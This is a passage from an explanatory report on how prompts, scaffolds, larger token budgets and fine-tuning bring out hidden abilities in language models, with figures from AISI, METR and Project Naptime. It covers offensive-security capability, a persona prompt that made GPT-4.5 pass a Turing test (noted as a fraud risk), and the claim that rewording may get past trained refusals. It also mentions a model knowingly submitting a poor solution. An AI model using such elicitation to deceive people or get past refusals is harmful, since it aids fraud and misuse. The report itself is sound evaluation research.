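It is unclear whether the later training taught the models some reasoning or made it easier to bring out what they already had. Kojima and colleagues found no sign in OpenAI's published description that the company had designed the data for multi-step reasoning, but they list the lack of public detail about training data as a limitation. The results in the table weakly support the second explanation. The original model did much better with worked examples than with the bare phrase, while text-davinci-001 did better with the phrase, as one would expect if its training had mainly made it more likely to follow instructions.

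One could also object that the worked examples taught the 2020 model how to do the problems. Three findings count against this as the main explanation:

- The phrase "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, yet it raised the original model's score from 3.3% to 19.0%.
- A smaller version of the original GPT-3, with 6.7 billion parameters, gained almost nothing from the same prompts. Its score went from 1.5% to 2.3% with the phrase, and from 4.0% to 6.3% when the examples included working. If the prompt supplied the skill, the small model should have benefited more.
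- *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that examples with faulty reasoning helped a model about as much as examples with valid reasoning. The examples seem mostly to show the model what form its answer should take.

Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, note that nobody had explicitly trained models to reason in this way. They conclude that researchers may not know everything that current models can do with a few examples in the prompt. GPT-3's scores support that conclusion if we count only those of the 2020 model, not its successor's.

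### How much depends on the exact words

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on text-davinci-002, which scored 17.7% with no phrase added. "Let's think step by step" did best at 78.7%, and "Let's think about this logically" scored 74.5%. "Let's think" alone scored only 57.5%, so a tester who stopped there would have missed another 21 points. "Don't think. Just feel." (18.8%) and "Abrakadabra!" (15.5%) made little difference.

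Some tasks needed more skill in writing the prompt. Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them tried their best but could not write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked. A third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. Without that prompt, the team might reasonably have concluded that the model could not reverse a list.

Other apparent gains came only from the answer format. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions on which guessing should get about half right. Without written reasoning, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% with one way of asking for the final answer and 54.3% with another. The lower score almost certainly reflects answers in the wrong form. With written reasoning it scored 54.8%, so the reasoning added essentially nothing. The MultiArith result is much more reliable, because the same change in format raised the score without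 written reasoning only from 17.7% to 22.7%.

Reasoning lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, from 68.8% to 64.6%. In some of the failures, the model reasoned sensibly but then named several options instead of choosing one.

### BIG-Bench Hard

In October 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting on BIG-Bench Hard, a broader test than primary school arithmetic. It consists of 23 tasks from the much larger BIG-Bench collection, ranging from recommending films to multi-step arithmetic. The researchers kept a task only if human raters had done it, a program could score it, and the best model with a reported result had not beaten the average rater. According to *Chain of Code* (2023), the tasks come with ready-made chain-of-thought prompts.

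Researchers put together a collection of 23 tasks as beyond the models of the time, since no reported model had beaten the average human rater on any of them. Within months, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17 when prompted to write out their reasoning. The improvement came largely from the change of prompt, but not entirely, because Codex was not among the models in the earlier results.

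High scores on BIG-Bench Hard also need careful interpretation. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder replacement, points out that models can solve some of the problems by shortcuts. In a task where models name shapes from drawing commands, the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three commands of a certain type. A model that has learned this pattern can answer without using geometry, whether or not it writes out its reasoning.

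### Chess in one version of GPT-3.5

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continued text instead of holding a conversation. Within days, users reported that it played surprisingly good chess if the prompt looked like the written record of a game, in the usual notation, so that the next item in the text was a move. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested it against chess programs and estimated its strength at about 1750 Elo, the level of a decent club player. It made an illegal move in 16% of games. The chat version of GPT-3.5 and even GPT-4 played much more erratically.

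People who concluded that "GPT-3.5 can't play chess" had probably tried the chat version, which has different weights from the instruct version, so users corrected that conclusion partly by testing another model. But the instruct version's weights did not change between its release and the discovery that it could play chess, and OpenAI had not advertised that ability. The format of the prompt probably matters because the internet is full of game records, many of them from strong players, so a good move is a likely continuation of such a record. A question about chess in ordinary prose resembles a different kind of text.

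### Reasoning becomes the default

Developers soon trained models to do what users had been prompting them to do. By 2023, according to Branwen, it was standard to train models on reasoning written by other models. Models trained specifically to reason were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In May 2026, one such model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. Users of these models do not need to ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the gap that Kojima and colleagues found has largely closed.

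However, the models still depend on writing things out. A 2026 study by Woodruff and colleagues, listed in Branwen's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, estimated that without a chain of thought, leading models succeed half the time on problems that take a person about three minutes. On AISI's hacking tasks, where a model could work at length, models handled tasks that take a person hours, even at a stricter success rate. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a tester who switches reasoning off today could underestimate a model much as someone who asked GPT-3 for a bare answer did. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only about a fifth of papers on such models disclose the reasoning setting, so readers often can't tell whether this has happened.

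Asking a model to think step by step now adds little. In June 2025, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School reported that the request brought marginal gains, if any, in models built to reason, and made them slower. It also made little difference to the many ordinary chat models that had begun to reason in steps without being told. Similarly, Jo and Wilson's rewordings mattered less for GPT-4.1 than for small models.

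### A persona and the Turing test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an exception. In a Turing test, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analyzed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator talked to a human and an AI system side by side for five minutes.

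Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 one of two prompts in a Turing test. Both prompts told it to convince the interrogator that it was human and included the rules of the game and recent news. The longer prompt added a persona: a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human, rather than the real person, in 36% of games without the persona and 73% with it. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the persona raised the figure from 38% to 56%.

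Interrogators picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the human only 23% of the time, so they were not simply guessing. The persona's success is also unlikely to be a fluke of selection, because Jones and Bergen chose it in an earlier trial of five prompts and seven models, then tested it in new games with two separate groups of people.

The persona changed the verdict most clearly among the undergraduates, who picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 27.7% of games without it and 69.2% with it. Among the online workers, the figures were 42.1% and 75.5%. The 42.1% was not significantly below the 50% expected from guessing, so by the test's usual logic one could say that GPT-4.5 had fooled this group even without the persona.

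Jones and Bergen ask whether credit for the success belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, and call this "a distinction without a difference". They point out that programmers wrote ELIZA too, and that a developer could fine-tune a model to behave this way without the prompt. The fine-tuning argument is weak if, as Harding and Sharadin think, further training may produce a new model. A more persuasive argument is that the persona meets the test for fair help, because Jones and Bergen could write it before they knew what any interrogator would ask, and GPT-4.5 still had to improvise every reply.

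But the prompt did contain a strategy. The persona told the model not to pretend to know much, and interrogators were most often right when they judged how a witness handled questions or noticed that a witness lacked knowledge. GPT-4.5 did much worse when its instructions gave it only the goal. The result shows it can pass as human once a person has worked out how it should behave. That is enough for someone worried about fraud, since a fraudster can write a persona as easily as a psychologist can.

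### Where large gains from wording may remain

The results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that training has closed the gaps developers knew about and wanted to close. Developers want models to be good at mathematics, so models now reason without being prompted by a special phrase. Companies have much less reason to train an assistant to sound like a bored teenager, and in that case a page of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. If this pattern holds generally, changes in wording are now most likely to produce large gains in behaviour that developers have ignored or trained against. Dangerous abilities often fall into this group, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests.

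This is an inference from a few studies of models that have since been surpassed, and GPT-4.5 did not go through the special training for reasoning. It is also hard to test directly, because a study can measure only the gains from prompts somebody has thought of. A small difference among twenty rewordings is weak evidence about a twenty-first that approaches the task differently. The two researchers who could not get a model to reverse a list, for example, had no way of knowing that a colleague would manage it.

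## Abilities brought out by tools, agent programs and more computation

A better prompt can change how a model approaches a task, but the model still only produces text. It can't open a file, run a program or look up a fact until someone connects it to software that can. Giving a model such tools and more computation has sometimes turned near-total failure into success without changing its weights. In other careful tests, similar efforts made little difference.

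### How a scaffold runs a model

Suppose an agent has to repair a web server that has stopped responding. The scaffold sends the model a text that describes the task, lists the tools and explains how to request them. The model replies with a request, such as a command that displays the server's error log. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model. The model then outputs a command to change a settings file, and the scaffold runs it. This continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

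Researchers call this simple loop ReAct. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also describes a more elaborate scaffold, Triframe. Before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated proposal.

The model has no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to send it the whole record each time, which uses tokens quickly. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has processed about 5 million tokens because it rereads the earlier steps on every call. The token budgets in AISI's tests include this rereading.

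A long record can also exceed the text a model can take in at once. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold had the model summarise its earlier steps whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. The summary replaced those steps so the agent could keep going.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester can spend extra computation on one long attempt, in which the agent explores and corrects its mistakes. Or the tester can run many short attempts that each start afresh, so that a bad early decision spoils only one of them. The scaffold must then choose among the answers. If the task is to write code, it can run an automatic test. Otherwise it can submit the most common answer or have a second model, trained to rate answers, pick one.

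How much extra attempts help depends on the method for choosing among them. A METR (2026) review of ways to measure agents cites a 2024 experiment by Bradley Brown and colleagues, in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. But without an automatic checker, choosing answers by voting or with rating models stopped improving results after several hundred attempts, even though further attempts produced correct answers to more problems.

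If a checker can identify successful attempts, the cost of a success is easy to estimate. METR's review describes one measure, the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts, at one cent per attempt, costs $10,000 per success on average. A well-funded criminal group could easily afford that, though it is too expensive for most homework.

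Even when a model stops improving within one attempt, running more attempts can also produce a better result. RE-Bench is METR's set of open-ended machine learning research tasks. According to joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, performance within a single attempt at these tasks typically levels off. When METR's researchers ran more and more attempts and kept the best one, the results kept improving, though the researchers had expected them to level off too. Agents can usually see their score while working on RE-Bench, so a scaffold could run short attempts one after another and keep the best without human help.

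### Compute-equivalent gain

A calculator, a voting scheme and a better scaffold improve scores on different tests, so it is hard to tell which matters most. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert each improvement into the extra training computation that would have had the same effect, which they call the compute-equivalent gain.

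Suppose a company trains a model with C = 10^24 arithmetic operations. On a test, the model scores 40% by itself and 55% with a new scaffold. If the company estimates that training a model to score 55% without the scaffold would take C′ = 5 × 10^24 operations, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C = 5. Both training runs should use computation as efficiently as possible, or the ratio will partly measure wasted computation.

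Researchers rarely have a model of exactly the right size for this comparison, so Davidson and colleagues often report a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain from the tools was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

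Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain of more than 9 on many tests. It needed no extra training but multiplied the running cost by about 10. On one mathematics test, using a trained verifier to choose among 100 generated solutions had a gain of more than 26 but multiplied the running cost by 200. The agent scaffold LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, at about 80 times the running cost.

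Davidson and colleagues took scores from other papers instead of running their own experiments. The systems they compared sometimes differed in more than the technique, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. They also calculated each gain at only one model size, although some techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, help larger models more. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the gains of several techniques.

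The gains are also mostly limited to particular kinds of task, while more training tends to improve almost everything. For example, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, combined with voting, gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 2,000 on two mathematics tests but only a little over 6 on two broader science tests. The compute-equivalent gain also becomes enormous where extra training would have helped very little. A gain of 20 on arithmetic therefore doesn't make a model equal to one with 20 times the training.

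Running a model for longer can replace some training. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with a tenth of a larger model's computation needs roughly 25 times as much computation in use to match it. This ratio varies by task, and larger models get more out of each token on long, hard tasks.

### METR's 2024 study of GPT-4

In 2024, METR measured how much GPT-4 had improved as an agent from OpenAI's further training after pre-training and from about a year of METR's work on its own scaffold. METR tested the agents on 195 moderately easy tasks from 12 families, including programming puzzles, broken servers and questions that required web research. It had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents.

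With METR's most basic scaffold, GPT-4 with only pre-training solved 5% (±2 points) of the tasks, and OpenAI's June 2023 version solved 30% (±6). METR then kept the June 2023 model fixed and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the final scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose to 38% (±6), but the increase was not statistically significant.

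The large improvement therefore came from training that changed the weights. It was about as big as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. The study is poor evidence that scaffolds unlock large hidden abilities, and METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once a developer has trained the model competently for such work.

METR gave several reasons why its numbers could be too high or too low. It chose some task families because a GPT-4 agent could solve part of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pre-trained model, so the 5% is probably too low. On the other hand, it had no direct access to the weights and left many obvious techniques untried. The tasks also weren't dangerous, and abilities that developers don't train for may have more room for improvement.

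An agent program can also make a model look less capable than it is. METR ran GPT-4 in two publicly available agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and it did noticeably worse in both than in METR's most basic one. A tester who had chosen either public program would have underestimated GPT-4 without making an obvious mistake.

### Project Naptime

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark from 2024, includes tests in which a model must find a flaw in a short program and write an input that triggers it. The models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. But each model had to read the whole program and reply with only the answer, with no room to reason or try anything out first.

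Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this unrealistic because human experts form a guess, test it and revise it. They built a scaffold called Naptime that let a model look through the code, run its own small programs and watch the target program as it ran. The scaffold automatically checked whether an answer worked. Each attempt could have up to 16 steps.

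The table gives scores out of 1 on one of the two sets of tests. "Original" means Meta's prompt, which Glazunov and Brand reran. Where there were 20 attempts, the score is for the best one.

| Model | Original, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Original, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
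| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

Google's announcement described an improvement of up to 20 times, from 0.05 to 1.00, but this compares Meta's published score for one attempt with Naptime's score for ten or more. With equal numbers of attempts, GPT-4 Turbo's score rises from 0.02 to 0.71, or from 0.20 to 1.00. The improvement is still very large, and extra attempts alone don't explain it. Repeated runs of the original test produced only partial successes, and Glazunov and Brand expected that approach to level off at around 0.50.

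The tools helped much less on the other, harder set of tests. After Glazunov and Brand removed an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended from many of the problems, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 on one attempt with only an improved crash detector and 0.32 with all of Naptime's tools. With 20 attempts, the scores were 0.32 and 0.55. Before the fix, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts, up from 0.16 in Meta's paper, but the easy solution and the more dependable crash detection contributed to that increase.

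Glazunov and Brand did not think their agents were ready to do a security researcher's job. These exercises always contain a flaw, and the model knows where its input goes, whereas much of the real work is deciding where to look. Naptime overturned the narrower conclusion that the models of early 2024 could barely do the exercises.

### How much the choice of scaffold matters for later models

AI companies now sell scaffolds tuned for their own models, but METR found no clear advantage when it tested two of them against its own general-purpose scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared each with the scaffold it normally used for that model, which was ReAct for Claude and Triframe for GPT-5. It then resampled the results many times to see how far chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples,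 and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

Companies design these products mainly for work with a person who checks in regularly, whereas METR's agents work alone. In many runs, GPT-5 in Codex finished by offering further help, although there was no user. Claude Opus 4.5 once worked through a four-step plan, recognised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve browsing the web and reading files. The study ran five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, one that wrote a complete plan before acting, and one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5.

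The 28-point difference falls to 14 points if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures. The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Starace left the models' special reasoning modes switched off, which may have increased the benefit of a scaffold that forces the model to plan. Still, the results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

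METR's and Starace's results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from giving a model suitable tools and a working loop, and further refinements often add little. But a tester can't know beforehand which model will be an exception. Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in Starace's comparison, gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions.

### Capability as a curve

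Most tests allow a fixed budget and report one score. McFadyen and colleagues instead record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, and plot the share of runs that had succeeded by each token count. Suppose three of an agent's four runs succeed, after 1 million, 3 million and 20 million tokens. The curve reaches 25% at 1 million, 50% at 3 million and 75% at 20 million. A test that stopped at 10 million would report 50%, and readers could not tell from the report that another run would have succeeded with more tokens.

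If such a curve flattens early, a single score at a reasonable budget describes the model well, as METR points out in its review of measures. Readers often can't tell whether the curve flattened early. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources for five benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token budget.

In March 2026, AISI published its first results on how larger token budgets affect models' performance on hacking tasks. It had worked with Irregular, a security company, and each had tested older and newer models on its own private tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that many older models quickly stopped improving as the budget grew, because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. New models from November 2025 onward could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. About 8%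 of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains become steadily more expensive. Even so, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. A testing institute spends much more than this because it repeats many tasks many times, which an attacker may not have to do if one success is enough.

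AISI nevertheless kept using a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its main measure of progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains that the low limit keeps results comparable over time but acknowledges that they understate what the models can do. For example, AISI tested GPT-5.5 on the six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. Under the limit, it solved five of them every time. Without the limit, it solved all six every time.

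A few months later, AISI estimated time horizons at both budgets. For the best models, the horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the previous year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. With that difference, a horizon that seemed to double every four months at the smaller budget would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

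The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the 2-hour one. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation from a fitted curve. In May, AISI had written that success rates without the small token limit were too high for it to calculate a horizon. AISI also seems to have obtained the small-budget figures by cutting off long runs. An agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might have worked faster, which would make the true difference between the budgets somewhat smaller.

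A fixed token budget distorts the horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. When AISI examined its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, it found that an agent used thousands of tokens on a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that determine the horizon. One exercise simulated an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

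*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives two reasons why spending on AI rises. Models may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more computation on jobs that would take a person the same amount of work. Only the second makes AI more expensive relative to people. AISI found that token use rises roughly in line with human working time, which suggests that much of the growth in spending comes from larger jobs rather than brute force.

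### Where more computation did not help

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside security. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in the same simple scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in five of those runs it was told whether its answers were right. It could submit any number of answers, and on most benchmarks a run counted as a success if any of them was correct. The table shows the average gain in percentage points when the budget rose from the usual level to the largest they tried.

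| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

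The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already allow large token budgets for these tasks, so the comparison starts after most of the benefit has been gained. When AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million, it found an improvement of about 25% on software tasks. The gain on FrontierMath is real, but its size is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the models differed a lot.

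By contrast, giving models more than 600 times HealthBench's usual token budget, which is very small, barely changed the results. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. A model that gives medical advice in a conversation gets no such feedback, so it has little basis for correcting itself.

HealthBench scores rose when McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit several answers and counted the best one. Nearly all of this gain came within three submissions, so it took few tokens. Splitting the same total budget across ten separate attempts also raised the chance of at least one good answer from about 50% to 78%. But someone still has to identify the good answer. When the researchers counted only a model's first or last answer, scores dropped more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark, because models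 often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

### Why early curves flattened and later ones kept rising

In 2024, METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while in 2026 AISI's agents were still improving at 50 million. This is partly because METR chose moderately easy tasks and set the budget at least ten times higher than an efficient solution would need. Once an agent has solved every task it can, more tokens don't help. AISI's tasks were much longer, so more of them needed a larger budget.

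The models had also improved. MIRI's analysis found that performance eventually levels off for models of every period, but the largest useful budget has grown over time. Newer models get more out of a single long attempt. On all five of McFadyen and colleagues' main benchmarks, splitting the budget among ten short attempts helped newer models less than it helped older ones. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Most of the improvement between generations came from solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably. Savings in tokens were less consistent.

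A model's age can't fully explain how much it gains from a larger token budget. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on its software tasks, it raised the budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million in case 8 million was too few, and the time horizon barely changed. Yet Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, the month in which AISI began to see large gains from bigger budgets. The METR measurement was preliminary and involved a single model, but McFadyen and colleagues also found little further gain on software tasks once the budget was large. AISI says it doesn't know how far its results extend beyond security. A tester therefore has to measure how performance changes with budget for the kind of task in question, rather than assume that results from another field apply.

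### Whether a tool reveals an ability or supplies it

When a model solves a problem with a calculator, the calculator does the arithmetic. The calculator is fair under the rule that help is fair if the tester could have written it before seeing the question. But that rule is designed to catch leaked answers, and it doesn't show how much of the skill came from the tool.

Testing the same tool with different models can help show whether a skill comes from the tool or the model. If a weak model does as well with the tool as a strong one, the tool probably supplied most of the skill. In Naptime, the tools let a model test its guesses, but the model had to come up with them. With one attempt each, the same tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.71 but GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 0.01 to 0.04, which suggests that the tools did not supply most of the skill.

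Comparing a weak model with a strong one is fair only if the tester also gets the best out of the weak model. Glazunov and Brand noticed that the smaller models often didn't realise they were supposed to look for a security flaw, because Meta's prompt never mentioned one. When they added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. Part of the gap between weak and strong models had come from how well they guessed what the tester wanted.

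Toolformer beat GPT-3 at mathematics largely because it could use a calculator. The model itself had to recognise when a sum was needed and write it down correctly, so it seems most accurate to credit the ability to the model with a calculator. When assessing a danger, the distinction between what a model can do alone and what it can do with a tool matters little if the tool is free, since anyone who has the model can get the tool too, but it matters a great deal if the tool is a robotic chemistry laboratory, which few people own.

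Some scaffolds also contain less obvious human judgement. In METR's 2024 study, the model that chose among eight actions was trained on thousands of human ratings. Feedback during a test can also supply knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback, and 25.2 points when they were told after each submission whether it was correct. An intruder gets this kind of feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or doesn't, but a scientist who asks a model an open question has no answer key to check the answer against.

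## When fine-tuning reveals an ability and when it teaches one

A new prompt or scaffold doesn't change a model's weights, so those weights must already have supported whatever the model then does. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and enough of it can teach a model almost anything. Suppose the October team in the invented timeline had fine-tuned the model on hacking exercises instead of writing a scaffold, and the model had then solved 13 of the 20 tasks. The team might have brought out an ability the model already had in March, or it might have taught the model to hack.

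Scores alone can't show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and a missing one can produce the same score before fine-tuning, and that more training data raises the score in both cases. The difference matters a lot for misuse risk, because a person with a few examples and little computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability. Teaching a missing ability takes more information, and it is easier to predict how much.

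Harding and Sharadin suggested the amount of training as a rough guide. Researchers have since looked for something more exact to count.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* that fine-tuning mostly reveals abilities a model already has. According to their "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Human raters judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The training examples contained only a tiny part of the knowledge the model needed to write those answers, so most of that knowledge must have come from pre-training.

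However, raters' preferences depend a lot on style and format, where the hypothesis is most plausible anyway. It less clearly covers skills such as working as an agent. In METR's 2024 study, most of GPT-4's improvement as an agent came from OpenAI's further training. METR's scores are consistent with that training having revealed skills the pre-trained model already had, as the hypothesis would predict, or having taught it new ones.

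### How few weights need to change

If fine-tuning only reveals an ability, a very small change to the weights should be enough. Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). They trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning the model still got. For example, if full fine-tuning raises a pre-trained model's test score from 20% to 80%, and training only a few parameters raises it to 50%, the model has got half of the benefit.

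Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. The result held across task types, model families and model sizes, including models trained to reason.

A 32-bit parameter can hold at most 32 bits of information, so 100 of them can hold at most 400 bytes, about three or four sentences of text. That is too little to hold a course in mathematics, so most of the recovered performance must come from the weights that did not change. Training only a few parameters is better evidence of this than training on only a few examples, because 100 parameters can store no more than 400 bytes even after a million examples.

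The result doesn't show that all fine-tuning is elicitation. "Up to half" describes the best cases, and recovering most of the rest took about a hundred times as many parameters. Some of the gap may also come from answer format, as it did on StrategyQA, and a few parameters could plausibly correct that. The paper calls the parameter count only a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching. To use it, researchers also need to know how many parameters a task takes when the model has to learn it from scratch.

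### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues' later measure uses the amount of information in the training data instead of the number of parameters. They explain it with a story about a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob.

Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical copy. They both have the original model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Bob also has the training questions but not the answers, called labels. Sending the new weights could take billions of bits, so Alice sends the labels instead, and Bob repeats the training.

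Alice uses the model to compress the labels. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to send it. A label with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 93% takes only about 0.1 bits. This number of bits is also the model's loss on that label. After each label, Alice and Bob train their copies in the same way, so the copies stay identical. As the model gets better at predicting the labels, they take fewer bits to send.

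The total cost overstates what the model has learned, because even the finished model can't predict new labels perfectly. If its average loss on new test questions is L, it would still need about L bits for each label. Donoway and colleagues subtract this remaining cost and call the result the excess description length:

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first label just before the model trains on it, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second, and so on up to the last of the n labels.

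Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the loss starts at 1 bit per label and ends at 0.1 bits. If the loss drops suddenly after 10 labels, it is 0.9 bits above its final value for each of those 10 and equal to its final value for the other 990, so the excess loss sums to 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. If the loss instead falls in a straight line over all 1,000 labels, it averages 0.55 bits, and the excess sums to 1,000 × (0.55 − 0.1) = 450 bits.

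Memorised answers don't add to the sum. If the labels were random coin flips, the model's loss would be 1 bit on each label when it first saw it. The loss on new questions would also stay at 1 bit, even if the model memorised every old answer, so the sum would be zero.

The 9-bit case is what we would expect if the model already had the ability and only needed to learn what the task was. A model could sensibly answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example may be enough to show which kind of answer the trainer wants, and the model can then apply what it already knows to thousands of other questions.

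### What a large sum shows

The sum also depends on the training method, so these totals alone don't show that the 9-bit run revealed an ability and the 450-bit run taught one. Donoway and colleagues describe two runs with the same model and data, but one has a learning rate ten times lower, so each label changes the weights less. Its loss falls more slowly during the first pass through the data, which makes its sum larger, even if both runs eventually reach the same final loss. The 450-bit run could therefore have revealed a latent ability using a low learning rate.

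Comparing the sum per label across training runs on data sets of different sizes is more informative. In the table's three invented cases, the loss starts at 1 bit. In the first two, the ability is latent, and enough passes over as few as 20 labels lower the final loss to 0.1 bits. In the third, the model has to learn 100 unrelated facts, and each label shows it one of them at random. Its loss is 0.1 bits on questions about facts it has seen and 1 bit on the rest.

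| Number of labels | Latent, loss drops after 10 labels | Latent, low learning rate | 100 facts to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 180 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

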